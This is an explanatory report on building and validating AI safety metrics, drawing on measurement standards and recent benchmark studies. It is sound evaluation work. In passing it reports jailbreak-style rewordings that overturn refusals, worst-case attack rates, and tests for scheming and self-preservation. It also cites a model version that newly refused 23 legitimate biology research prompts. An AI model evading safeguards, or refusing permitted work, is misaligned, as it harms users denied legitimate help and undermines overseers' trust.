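# Measurement frameworks for defining and reporting AI safety metrics

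## How measurement standards build a metric

An AI safety metric is a number, or a category such as "pass", that describes how safe an AI system is in some respect. Developers publish these metrics when they release a model, and outside testers, customers and regulators use them to decide how far to trust it. Software engineers and security managers faced a similar problem earlier, and international standards bodies wrote a general procedure for building a metric. The procedure starts with a question that somebody has to answer, then specifies a property of the thing under test, a way to count or score that property, and a rule for what follows from the result.

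If a company announces that "model X is 97% safe", readers can't interpret the claim without knowing what the company measured, how, and for which decision. The figure could be the share of harmful requests that drew no harmful reply, the share of users who reported no trouble last month, or the share of test categories in which the model passed. A model may do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Whether 97% is acceptable also depends on what the failures are. Many buyers would accept the remaining 3% if they were rude jokes, but nobody should if they were working instructions for a nerve agent.

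In an invented example, a company sends its chat assistant 400 harmful requests and gets 12 harmful replies. It also sends 400 harmless requests, and the assistant refuses 36 of them. "97% safe" would fairly describe the results on the harmful requests, since 388 of the 400 drew no harmful reply. But the assistant answered only 91% of the harmless requests, and it did what the company wanted on 752 of the 800 requests, or 94%. An assistant that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful requests and 0% on the harmless ones.

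Metrology, the science of measurement, has a general version of this requirement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the field's reference vocabulary. According to a note in JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement*, a measurement presupposes a description of the quantity suited to the intended use of the result, a procedure, and a calibrated measuring system operating under specified conditions. The announcement about model X includes none of these.

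### From a question to a verdict

The definitions below come from the standard *Systems and software engineering* (2017), usually called ISO/IEC/IEEE 15939. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE publish it jointly.

The chain begins with an *information need*, the insight somebody requires to manage objectives, goals, risks and problems. The invented company needs to know whether its assistant gives harmful replies rarely enough to open it to the public. Every later step depends on this question. If the company wanted to know whether last month's retraining helped, it would need a second run on the older version, and a fixed threshold would be of little use.

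An *entity* is an object that someone characterises by measuring its attributes. It can be a process, a product, a project or a resource. The company's entity is a product, the assistant that the public will use, including its standing instructions and filters. The model without them would be a different entity and might well produce a different count. The name "model X" could refer to either, so readers can't tell from it which one the testers used.

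An *attribute* is a property of the entity that people or automated tools can distinguish by amount or kind. The example has two attributes, the assistant's tendency to reply harmfully to harmful requests and its tendency to refuse harmless ones. "Safety" is too broad to be an attribute here, because nobody can tell more of it from less without first specifying which behaviour to look at. It is probably best treated as a *measurable concept*, the ISO/IEC/IEEE term for the abstract relationship between attributes and information needs.

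The next step is the *measurement method*, a logical sequence of operations, described in general terms, for quantifying an attribute on a stated scale. The company's method is to send each request, have a grader judge the reply against a written rule, and count the replies that break it. A *measurement procedure* specifies the details, which here are the 400 requests, the wording of the rule, and the assistant's settings. In AI testing, the choice of requests and the scoring rule strongly affect the result, so "method" includes them from here on.

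ISO/IEC/IEEE divide methods into subjective methods, which involve human judgement, and objective methods, which rest on numerical rules. If people grade the replies, the company's method is subjective, even though anybody can check the counting afterwards. In AI testing, a language model often grades another model's replies. This method does not clearly fit either category, because the grader is not a person and does not follow a numerical rule that somebody wrote down.

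The definition of a method also mentions a scale, and the standard lists four common types:

- on a nominal scale the values are categories;
- on an ordinal scale they are ranks;
- on an interval scale equal distances between values stand for equal amounts of the attribute;
- on a ratio scale the same holds, and zero means none of the attribute.

The example uses two of these scales. The grader labels each reply as harmful or not harmful, which is a nominal scale. The number of harmful replies is on a ratio scale, so 12 is twice as many as 6 and zero means the testers found none.

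A *base measure* is defined by an attribute and the method for quantifying it. It must also be functionally independent of other measures, which means roughly that it isn't computed from them. The base measures in the example are the 12 harmful replies, the 36 refusals, and the two totals of 400 requests, which are needed as denominators for the rates.

A *measurement function* is the algorithm or calculation that combines two or more base measures, and a *derived measure* is what comes out. Here the function is division:

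$$\text{harmful-reply rate} = \frac{12}{400} = 3\% \qquad\qquad \text{refusal rate} = \frac{36}{400} = 9\%$$

The company's 97% is also a derived measure, (400 − 12)/400.

Judging whether 3% is good requires an *analysis model*, an algorithm or calculation that combines one or more base or derived measures with decision criteria. The 2017 edition says only "model", but the longer name is clearer when the system under test is itself a model. *Decision criteria* are thresholds, targets or patterns that people use to decide whether to act or investigate further, or to describe how much confidence a result deserves. The company's one criterion is "at most 5% harmful replies", which allows 20 harmful replies to 400 requests. The testers found 12, so the result meets the criterion.

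The result of applying the analysis model is an *indicator*, a measure that estimates or evaluates the attribute with respect to the information need. Its value can be a number or a category, and in the example it is "criterion met". The company set no criterion for refusals, so the 9% refusal rate remains a derived measure rather than an indicator, and readers must judge for themselves whether it is a concern. The testers would add a plain-language interpretation of the indicator when reporting to the person who asked. ISO/IEC/IEEE call the indicator and its interpretation together an *information product*. In their example, a measured defect rate is compared with the planned one, and the interpretation states whether the difference is a problem.

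The everyday word "metric" covers base measures, derived measures and indicators, which is partly why "97% safe" is misleading. The announcement presents the figure as an indicator, as though somebody had compared it with a criterion and reached a verdict, but gives only a derived measure without its method.

### Where the chain comes from

The idea of starting from the question goes back at least to the Goal Question Metric approach, which the software engineer Victor Basili and his colleagues developed in the 1980s. They told engineers to state a goal, turn it into questions, and only then pick metrics to answer them. ISO and IEC published the first edition of 15939, which covered software, in 2002 and a second in 2007. The 2017 edition, the first with IEEE as a partner, also covers systems, and ISO confirmed it in December 2022.

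ISO/IEC/IEEE 15939 requires a cycle of four activities, in which an organisation commits to measuring, prepares, measures, and then evaluates how the measurement went. It does not catalogue or recommend measures. The requirements are in the clause on the process, while the full account of the chain, the "measurement information model", is in an annex that is informative only. A claim of conformance therefore concerns how an organisation runs its measurement and does not certify that any particular measure is good.

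ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2009), the first edition of standard 27004, applies the model to information security. It aims to find out whether an organisation's security controls work, and it illustrates the chain with the example of how well staff know they must comply with the security policy. It keeps most of the definitions from the 2007 edition of 15939 but renames the entity an "object", the analysis model an "analytical model", and the information product "measurement results". It also adds a caution, relevant to any safety metric, that no measurement of controls can guarantee complete security.

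The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2016), completely reorganises the standard around a companion standard's requirement that organisations monitor and evaluate their security. It moves the measurement model to an informative annex, although according to the foreword the theoretical foundation stayed the same. Practitioners seem to have welcomed the move. The consultancy site ISO27001security, in *ISO/IEC 27004*, calls the first edition academic in style and the second more practical, and says the old model "now languishes" in the annex. Working security managers seem to have wanted examples of metrics more than a theory of what a metric is, and AI developers may well feel the same. ISO27001security also reports that a third edition is in preparation and should appear before 2028.

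The related ISO/IEC 25000 series on software product quality builds its measures from "quality measure elements", which serve much the same purpose as base measures. The series now also includes a quality model for AI systems.

The nearest forerunner of an AI safety metric in this tradition is the *Safety Measurement White Paper* (2006) from Practical Software and Systems Measurement (PSM), a measurement programme that had influenced the development of 15939 and has its project office at a US Army arsenal. PSM's working group on safety and security examined whether the same chain could be used in system safety, the engineering discipline that identifies hazards in aircraft, weapons and other systems that can kill people. The white paper contains draft forms with the links filled in. In one of them, the entity is the set of hazard records in a tracking system, the attribute is the status of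 each hazard (open, or closed because the risk is acceptable), the base measure is the number of hazards in each status, and the derived measure is the percentage closed. The criteria come from project milestones and regulators' demands. As in the chat assistant example, each item gets a nominal label and the labels are counted.

PSM attached two warnings to that form. The count leaves out undiscovered hazards, and closing hazards early does not necessarily indicate a good safety process. The first warning applies to the assistant, whose 12 harmful replies came from 400 requests that the testers thought of. The count does not cover requests they didn't think of.

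The white paper also describes two ways people choose measures. Those who work top-down start with an information need and may find nothing suitable to measure. Those who work bottom-up start with what is already available and tend to end up with many numbers whose purpose nobody has considered. A safety team that runs a public benchmark because it exists is working bottom-up and should expect this problem. PSM recommend a compromise between the two approaches. They called their framework's suitability for safety work a working hypothesis and asked for field trials, and they did not claim to have shown that it makes systems safer.

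These standards were not written for AI models. The 2017 edition of 15939 allows for use outside systems and software engineering, but its worked examples deal with productivity, quality and project progress. PSM's guidance developed around things like lines of code and requirements, which don't change while someone counts them.

Even in software measurement, the chain can be complete and still leave doubt about what the number means. *A Goal-oriented Framework for Data Warehousing Quality Measurement* (Cachero and Pardillo, 2009) gives the example of a car company that wants its database software to be flexible, so that a sales manager can put together a new report without help. The measure adds the time taken to select the data to the time taken to compose the layout, and the total must not exceed 60 seconds. The manager wants flexibility, but the attribute on the paper's diagram is the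 structural complexity of the report, and the times measure how fast one person works. A quicker manager would therefore improve the score without any change to the software.

### The quantity one means to measure

In that example, the *measurand* shifts. This is metrologists' term for the quantity that one intends to measure. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM) defines the term, and the 15939 standard based its definitions of base measure, derived measure and scale on the VIM. The JCGM, which produces the VIM, is made up of eight international organisations, including ISO, IEC and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. The third edition dates from 2008, with minor corrections in 2012. The fourth, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), is in draft. ISO opened a ballot on it on 21 April 2026, which was due to close on 14 July.

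The draft adds a chapter on nominal properties, which matters for AI testing because so many AI safety scores begin as labels on single replies. JCGM notes that in the third edition, measurement includes counting but does not apply to nominal properties. On that view, a grader who labels a reply "harmful" has not measured anything, and measurement begins only when somebody counts the labels. (The 15939 standard is looser and admits nominal scales.) The draft keeps the definition of measurement, but its new chapter provides a vocabulary for the "examination" of nominal properties, including an entry on examination uncertainty, which would be a welcome recognised term for doubt about a label.

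The first two editions of the VIM defined the measurand as the particular quantity subject to measurement, but since the third edition it has been the quantity intended to be measured. An annotation in JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand* explains that the definition changed because the quantity being measured may differ from the intended one, and distinguishing the two often makes it possible to correct for the difference. In the entry's example, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but the rod is in a room at 23 °C, where its length is slightly different. Engineers know how much steel expands with temperature, so the correction is a simple calculation.

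The company with the chat assistant has also measured a different quantity from the one it wants to know. It wants to know how often the assistant will reply harmfully to the harmful requests that the public sends after release, but it has measured how often the assistant did so on 400 requests that its testers chose. It has no equivalent of the expansion coefficient for converting the measured rate into the one it wants, and it would have to define a harmful reply before anyone could look for one.

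## Defining the attribute to be measured

Before defining a harmful reply, a company has to decide what its metric will measure. A usable definition lets two people who read the same reply usually agree on whether it is harmful.

### Which thing has the attribute

The entity being measured can be the model, the product, or the product in use, which also includes the people who talk to the assistant and what they do with its answers. A value measured for one of these doesn't transfer to another. For example, if the company's filter stops most replies about explosives, the product will have a lower harmful-reply rate than the model, and a second company that licenses the model without the filter can't rely on the product's rate.

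Moving from the product to the product in use is harder, because people adapt. ISO's committee draft of technical report 42106, on benchmarking AI systems (2024), gives the example of cockpit automation, which researchers have linked to a loss of flying skill among pilots. Testing the autopilot would not reveal that loss. Users' intentions matter too, because the same capability can help a chemistry tutor and somebody who wants to cause harm, as Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*

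System safety engineers see safety as emerging from interactions among technical, human and organisational parts, so harm can occur even when every part works as intended. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby et al., 2025) applies this view to AI. For example, a fairness score for a dataset isn't a fairness score for a system trained on it.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) mostly treats the deployable system, including its prompts, tools, interfaces and guardrails, as the entity being measured. That is probably the best choice for a test before release, when the product is not yet in use. The company would still have to tell readers that its 3% describes the product under test conditions.

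### Starting from a list of qualities

A team can choose the attributes relevant to its question from a *quality model*, a standard list of the characteristics of good software, divided into subcharacteristics. The quality model for AI systems is ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, which extends ISO/IEC's general model for software. A revision is in draft, and CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* gives July 2027 as the publication date of the European version.

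arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page for software architects, lists nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. The AI model adds six subcharacteristics to the general one. They are functional adaptability, environmental sustainability, user controllability, transparency, robustness and intervenability (roughly, whether a person can step in while the system is running). It also loosens the definition of functional correctness, because systems built on machine learning don't usually give correct results in all circumstances.

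Safety in this model is the degree to which a product avoids harm to people, businesses, software, property or the environment, and it applies only "in a specified context of use". A chat assistant's detailed answer about toxic gases may be harmless in a tool for industrial chemists but dangerous in a homework helper for children, so the company can't claim safety in this sense until it has specified who will use the assistant and for what.

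The definition still doesn't give the company an attribute it can count, and none of the six AI additions falls under safety. ISO technical specification 25058 (ISO, 2024) gives guidance on using a quality model to evaluate AI systems. ISO plans a second edition with measures for the models in 25059.

In a worked case from the draft of report 42106, a company recommends training courses to its employees based on the courses that about 120,000 staff took. It worries about bias in that data and about stress to people whom the system steers towards the wrong course. ISO places the bias under functional suitability and the stress under usability (now called interaction capability). This classification identifies the kind of quality each concern involves, but the company would still have to find a measure, such as the precision of the recommendations for each group of employees.

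Lists of attributes also divide the subject differently. ISO/IEC 25059 treats security as a separate characteristic from safety, whereas Raza and colleagues include security and privacy in their safety dimension. A product that leaks personal data could therefore do badly on "safety" under Raza and colleagues' scheme and well under ISO/IEC 25059. Even a single standard can use one name for two attributes. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 25059:2024* (2024) shows "transparency" in both the product quality model and the quality in use model, which concern different entities.

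### Starting from the harm

The other source of attributes is hazard analysis. An analyst starts with a harm people could suffer, identifies the condition of the system that could lead to it, and then identifies the property that has to go wrong to produce that condition. Drawing on system safety, Rismani and colleagues define a *hazard* as a condition in which one or more attributes deviate from their expected bounds and create the potential for harm, and a *harm* as an adverse experience in somebody's life.

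Suppose the company wants to prevent fumes from household cleaners from poisoning people. One hazard is that the assistant explains to a malicious user how to fill a room with gas. Another is that it refuses to tell a worried parent which products must never be mixed, because the question contains the word "poison". The company can derive both of its attributes from these hazards. Someone who started from a quality model might well have classified the refusals as a usefulness problem and left them out of the safety case.

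The method depends on people thinking of the harm, a weakness that PSM also found in counts of known hazards. It also needs evidence that the property leads to the harm, and Rismani and colleagues found that researchers have produced very little of this evidence.

One review examined how computing researchers measure whether AI systems meet eleven ethical principles, such as fairness, privacy and non-maleficence. The reviewers searched two large databases for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023, then followed citations and asked three experts for additions. They kept 257 of the 1,618 papers they screened by title and abstract, and these contained 791 measures.

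For each measure, the team recorded the principle, the system component it was taken on, and whether its authors had given an explicit criterion. They then worked out the attribute, the hazard and the type of harm. Demographic parity, for example, compares how often members of different groups get a positive decision. The attribute is the distribution of the system's output, the hazard is an unequal distribution, and the harm could be that some people can't get a loan. Two researchers coded the first 100 measures independently and then agreed on an approach, and the lead author coded most of the rest. The team acknowledges that the links to hazards and harms are therefore partly a matter of interpretation.

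Of the 791 measures, 57.3% assess the model and 42.6% its output. Only 25.4% concern the interaction between users and output, and 16.2% the data. (A measure can count under several components.) The types of harm are spread more evenly:

| Type of harm | Measures | Component measured most often | A typical hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 (29.2%) | User–output interaction | Users rely too heavily on the system |
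| Social system | 205 (25.9%) | Model | Users can't make sense of how the system works |
| Allocative (lost resources or opportunities) | 198 (25.0%) | Model | Some groups get fewer beneficial decisions |
| Representational | 104 (13.1%) | Model | The model reinforces stereotypes |
| Quality of service | 53 (6.7%) | Model or output | The system works less well for some groups |

The review contains few measures of harmful replies. Fairness accounts for 46.4% of all the measures, while non-maleficence, the principle closest to the company's concern, is one of seven principles that share only 79. The review contains none for violence that technology makes easier. This is partly because the review mostly predates the large benchmarks of harmful requests to chatbots and concentrated on systems built for one application.

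Two other findings are more troubling for the use of hazard analysis as a source of attributes. Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with explicit criteria, and without expected bounds nobody can tell when a deviation has become a hazard. Researchers also had not traced any measurement on a component to a harm that users later experienced, so the link from attribute to harm, though plausible for many of these measures, remains an assumption.

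### From a broad concept to 400 labels

Both routes lead to phrases like "tendency to give harmful replies", which people can still read in many ways. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend a method that social scientists use for concepts such as democracy or ideology. It has four levels, and for a harmful reply they might look like this:

1. The *background concept* is everything that people mean by the term. It would include bomb recipes, insults, false medical advice, encouragement to self-harm and perhaps answers that merely upset someone.
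2. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition that ties the term to something observable. The company might decide that a reply is harmful if it contains at least one correct and specific step towards physically injuring a person.
3. The *measurement instruments* are the means of applying the definition, such as graders who know some chemistry, guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a rule for combining the labels.
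4. The *measurements* are the results, in this case 400 labels, one for each reply, of which 12 are "harmful".

In the terms of the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, the systematized concept defines the attribute, and the instruments belong to the measurement method. Wallach and colleagues use "indicator" differently from the standard, however. They use it for a variable that captures something observable, such as the number of times a text compares a social group to animals. Such a variable comes near the start of the ISO/IEC/IEEE chain, whereas the standard uses "indicator" for the interpreted result at the end.

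The choice of definition can change whether the assistant passes. Suppose that, besides the 12 harmful replies, the assistant gave instructions in another 10 cases but got the chemistry wrong. Those replies don't count under the definition above. If the company had defined a harmful reply as any attempt to help with a harmful request, the count would be 22, or 5.5%, and the assistant would fail the 5% criterion. Both definitions are defensible, because the narrower one measures the immediate danger to the public and the broader one better indicates what the assistant might do after its chemistry improves.

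A written definition lets people outside the testing team take part in choosing what to measure. If the definition counts only responses that contain a "step", a parents' group might object that it leaves out encouragement to self-harm. Better grading software would not answer that objection. But if two graders disagree about whether a particular step would work, the company needs better graders or clearer guidelines.

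Machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, according to Wallach and colleagues. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only a broad definition of a stereotype. The paid online workers who helped build them had to rely on their own understanding, and workers may differ on whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Concepts that sound technical also need precise definitions. To measure how often a model repeats its training data, researchers first have to decide how long a repeated passage must be and whether a translation counts.

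### Does the measure capture the concept?

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept that people say it captures. With a steel rod, one can compare a new instrument with a trusted one, but nobody has a reference value for harmfulness. Wallach and colleagues therefore list seven kinds of evidence, none of which settles the matter alone. The company could look for each of them:

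- Face validity: do the definition and the grading rules look reasonable to a colleague, or to anyone the results will affect?
- Content validity: do specialists think that the definition includes the important kinds of harmful reply and leaves out the rest, and do the grading rules follow it?
- Convergent validity: does a second set of graders, working separately from the same definition, get similar results?
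- Discriminant validity: do the labels differ from those for another property, such as rudeness? If every rude reply gets the label "harmful", the graders may be responding to tone.
- Hypothesis validity: do the results agree with something already known? A version of the assistant without safety training should score worse.
- Predictive validity: do the results predict something outside the test, such as reports of abuse after release?
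- Consequential validity: what happens when people use the measure? Developers who train the assistant to lower its harmful-reply count may raise the number of refusals.

Evidence for a definition holds only for the context in which it was collected. A definition that works for adults in one country needs rechecking before a company applies it to teenagers in another.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to an attribute very close to the company's. They follow a view from psychology that a test can measure an attribute only if the attribute exists and causes the results. So they asked whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could cause the scores on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. On three of its four relevant datasets, models passed between 92% and 94% of the items on average, which left too little variation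 to analyse. For the fourth, HarmBench, they had results for 81 models on 398 requests.

If there is one such tendency, a standard formula from psychological testing should predict the results well:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ passes item } j) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

Here θᵢ is the strength of the model's tendency to refuse, bⱼ is the item's difficulty, aⱼ is how sharply the item separates models with strong tendencies from those with weak ones, and σ turns the result into a probability. The team fitted the formula to 80% of the results and used it to predict the rest. They compared it with a version that gives each model three separate tendencies, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

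Three tendencies predicted the results much better, with a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.258, against 0.470 for the formula above and 0.322 for the best variant with a single tendency. The copyright items differed most from the others. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a text depends much more on whether the model memorised it than on whether it declines harmful requests. When they removed those items, two tendencies still did better than one, but by less (0.278 against 0.293). The case for counting copyright separately therefore looks strong, but the case for separating direct requests from scenarios is weaker.

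The mixture also affected comparisons between developers. When the team matched models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the single score, the two groups still passed 13 items at different rates. When the team matched them on each kind of request separately, the rates differed on only one item. The sample is small, models from the same developer resemble one another, and two language models did the grading, so the results may not hold for other benchmarks. Still, the company should check what kinds of request are among its 400 before it treats 12 as the value of one attribute.

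### How safety benchmarks define their terms

Few developers of safety benchmarks seem to do this work thoroughly. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They searched the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, along with a preprint library, for papers with "benchmark" and a safety-related word in the title or abstract. They read and coded the benchmarks in batches until new ones stopped showing new patterns, which happened after 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the coding.

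Only 79 of the benchmarks (38%) base their definitions, or their proxies for harm, on an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard. An outside source gives readers something to check the definition against. It doesn't determine whether a benchmark is good, since a team can write a careful definition of its own, or borrow one from a law and then grade replies carelessly.

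Coverage is also narrow. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by how well people know and understand the risks they test for. They found that 170 (81%) test for known and verified risks, such as toxic language or a fixed list of attacks. Another 33 test for new forms of an anticipated risk, five cover problems that researchers in other fields understand but safety testers overlook, and two cover entirely unforeseen behaviour. Most of the benchmarks (143, or 68%) use a single request and reply, although people often have long conversations with assistants. Yu and colleagues treat the exact counts as indicative, and they define safety broadly enough to include fairness and privacy.

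Definitions are a problem outside safety too. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language model benchmarks, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports were selected from 46,114 articles. More than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition or none at all, and slightly under half came without argument or evidence that they measured the intended concept.

### What the standards offer on validity

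The ISO/IEC/IEEE chain is arguably part of the problem, since it covers how to compute a number but not how to check whether the number is meaningful. The car company completed every link in the chain and still timed its sales manager instead of measuring how flexible its software was.

ISO/IEC 25020, the framework for building quality measures in the 25000 series, includes one annex on assessing the reliability of measurement and the validity of quality measures, and another on the 15939 chain (ISO, 2019). The first annex implies that a well-formed measure can be invalid. However, both annexes are informative, so an organisation can conform to the standard without following them, and the one on validity takes up two of 27 pages. ISO confirmed the standard in 2025 without revising it. The objection is therefore only partly fair, because the standards discuss validity but do not require organisations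 to assess it. A company that wants its harmful-reply rate to stand up to scrutiny will have to do more than conform.

### Social science or engineering

Wallach and colleagues think AI evaluation should turn to the social sciences to define what it measures. Concepts like stereotyping and harm are abstract and contested across cultures and uses, and social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring concepts of this kind. They also argue that measuring the behaviour and effects of AI systems has become a new kind of social science, because these systems do subjective, human tasks among large numbers of people. They don't recommend giving models tests designed for humans, because such a test may not measure the same thing in a machine.

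The case for engineering starts from how people want to use the numbers. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the powerful mathematical tools used by reliability engineers and risk analysts work only on variables whose scales have known properties. A carefully debated definition of harm doesn't by itself provide such a scale. If one product scores 6% and another 3%, an analyst can't tell from the definition whether the first is twice as dangerous.

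Perrier would use metrology for physical signals from the hardware, such as the amount of computation, and methods closer to psychological testing for behaviour such as scheming, where a system pursues hidden aims. He also wants a formal account of when a number represents anything. For instance, if testers can rank systems by whether one is at least as capable as another, the scores should preserve that ranking.

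This division by type of attribute seems right, and it narrows the disagreement. Logs can show whether an AI agent deleted a file outside its permitted folder, and a panel on the meaning of deletion would add little. But when the question is whether a joke demeans disabled people, they may notice things that an engineer would miss. Wallach and colleagues mention that their own definition of demeaning text could overlook the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational".

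Many safety attributes involve both factual questions and value judgments. A chemist can establish whether the assistant's instructions would work, but not whether the company should count instructions that anyone can find in a library. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) describes the concepts behind safety benchmarks as "inherently normative, context-dependent constructs". The company needs an open argument about values to settle the normative part of the definition, and it needs engineers to find out how the replies could lead to injuries.

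Perrier raises another problem that neither discipline solves. Repeating a measurement is a good check on its reliability only if the thing being measured stays the same, and AI systems can change between tests in ways that testers can't observe directly.

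## Keeping the attribute the same from one test to the next

A steel rod measured on Monday will be the same length on Friday if the room is at the same temperature. If an engineer gets a different result, the ruler is probably at fault. When a company retests its AI assistant and counts 20 harmful replies instead of 12, it is harder to tell whether the assistant has changed, the graders have changed, or the second batch of replies was worse by chance.

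Perrier gives four reasons why AI is harder to measure than length. AI systems have many attributes that overlap or lack clear definitions. The systems change as developers retrain them. Testers observe most attributes indirectly, through answers to test questions. Their behaviour also depends heavily on context.

A model can give few harmful replies without refusing most harmful requests. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), attacks on the model GPT-6-Luna succeeded 2.7% of the time on average, while a keyword search found explicit refusals in 46.0% of its replies. About half of the requests therefore drew neither a harmful reply nor an explicit refusal, so a new version could refuse more often without giving fewer harmful replies.

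Context is a larger problem. Engineers can correct a rod's measured length for temperature, but nobody has even a complete list of the conditions that affect a chat assistant's behavior.

### Attaching the conditions to the attribute

It helps to write the attribute as a function. Let *h*(*v*, *c*) be the probability that version *v* of a model gives a harmful reply under conditions *c*, which include the wording of the request, the standing instructions, the settings, the tools and the safeguards. To get a single number for version *v*, testers need an operator, a rule that reduces the values under many conditions to one. Safety work mostly uses three:

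$$\text{propensity}(v) = \sum_{c} p(c)\,h(v,c)$$

$$\text{worst case}(v) = \max_{a \in \text{attacks}} h(v,a)$$

$$\text{capability}(v) = \max_{e \in \text{elicitation conditions}} s(v,e)$$

Propensity is the average rate when each condition *c* occurs with frequency *p*(*c*). The worst case is the highest rate that any attack achieves. Capability is the best score *s* on a task across the prompts, tools and settings that testers use to draw out the model's full ability (*elicitation*). For a dangerous capability, the score could be the share of requests that get a correct harmful step after the developer switches off the safeguards.

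Suppose that the company's 400 harmful requests consist of 300 plain ones and 100 that ask for the same kind of thing as part of a story, and that it also tests a rival's assistant. All the numbers here are invented:

| Conditions | Company's assistant | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests (300) | 9 harmful replies (3%) | 3 harmful replies (1%) |
| Requests within a story (100) | 3 harmful replies (3%) | 5 harmful replies (5%) |
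| Most successful attack | 10% | 40% |
| Safeguards off, basic prompt | 30% | 50% |
| Safeguards off, expert prompt | 70% | 55% |

The rival has a lower propensity, 2% against 3%, and a lower capability, 55% against 70%. The lower capability means its model contains less knowledge that could hurt anyone. But its worst case is four times as bad, and a determined attacker would choose it. Which assistant is safer depends on whether the company is more worried about ordinary users or about attackers.

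Each result also depends on which conditions the testers included. If three-quarters of the requests had been stories, the rival's propensity would have been 4% and the company's still 3%, which reverses the order. Testers who stopped after the basic prompt would have concluded that the rival's model was more capable. The two maxima also cover only the attacks and prompts that the testers tried. A better attack or prompt can raise them, so a result such as "no attack succeeded more than 10% of the time" depends partly on how hard the testers worked.

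Benchmark developers seldom state which operator they use for safety. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of their 210 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. This proportion measures a propensity, but over whatever mixture of items the developers collected, which may be very different from what users send. Anthropic is more explicit about the mixture in tests it generated with a tool called Bloom. For behaviours such as self-preservation, it reports the share of 100 test runs that score at least 7 out of 10 for the presence of the behaviour. It repeats this with three separately generated sets and reports the spread, so readers can see how much the rate depends on the set of scenarios used.

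### New versions and old names

A provider can change a model without changing the name that customers use to reach it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two sets of tests in which a simulated user shows signs of delusional thinking over a long conversation. Both sets used the same name for GPT-5 in OpenAI's programming interface (API). In mid-August 2025, bad behaviours, such as encouraging the delusion, outweighed good ones, such as pushing back, by roughly ten to one. In early October, good behaviours outweighed bad ones by about the same ratio.

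The August results came from the benchmark's original tests, and the comparison used only 14 opening prompts, so a difference in procedure might explain some of the change. But GPT-4o's results changed little between the two dates in the same comparison, which makes that explanation less likely.

A date in the model's name may not help either. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a GPT-4o endpoint (the address to which a program sends its requests) whose name includes a fixed date in August 2024. In May 2026, the study found that the model's preferences strongly affected the agents it was grading. It found no effect in eight identical runs in June. The researchers checked the protocol and the endpoint, and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. This conclusion rests on one case, and a software fault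 they missed could also have produced eight results of exactly zero.

Even when the provider announces a new version, customers can't predict whether the attribute will rise or fall. *RefusalBench* (2026) ran 141 prompts about biological research five times each on three successive versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 kept all the earlier refusals and added 23 more, which affected legitimate research and didn't help catch harmful requests. By contrast, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tested models that accept images as well as text, found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than the versions before them.

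### Wording and chance

Even with the version held fixed, rewording a request can change the reply. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of reworded harmful prompts, yet for about a third of the original prompts, at least one rewording was not refused. Both figures describe the same replies, but the first is close to a propensity, while the second applies a worst-case operator to each prompt. The researchers did not adapt their rewordings to the model's replies, as an attacker would, so the worst-case figure could well be higher. Rewording overturned more than 20% of the refusals for some written material, such as ransomware notes, but none of the refusals for working malware.

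The same problem affects refusals of harmless requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) introduces a set of 10,000 prompts, grouped so that those in each group have the same intent but different phrasing. A model can accept one phrasing and reject a close paraphrase, and its overall rate of false refusals may not show this. The company's 9% refusal rate could mean that the assistant always refuses the same 36 questions, or that it might refuse almost any question if it is worded a certain way.

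Chance affects test results because language models pick their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of random choices. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models at four temperatures with five seeds each. A grading model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label over the 20 runs.

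Even at temperature zero, 5–12% of the prompts changed label, although the model always takes the most likely next word and the seed should make no difference. Larsen attributes this to rounding in the processors' arithmetic and to a grader that sometimes labelled inconsistently. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the verdict from many runs 92.5% of the time. Its verdicts were least consistent on copyrighted material, which was also the group of items that didn't fit a single tendency to refuse in Stewart and colleagues' analysis.

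These were small models, and a change from refusal to partial answer is less serious than one from refusal to compliance. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in a total, so the company's count of 12 will vary less than the individual labels do. (Confidence intervals address how much a count varies by chance.) But a single run is poor evidence about any particular request, so the company will want to send a request about something as dangerous as nerve agents more than once.

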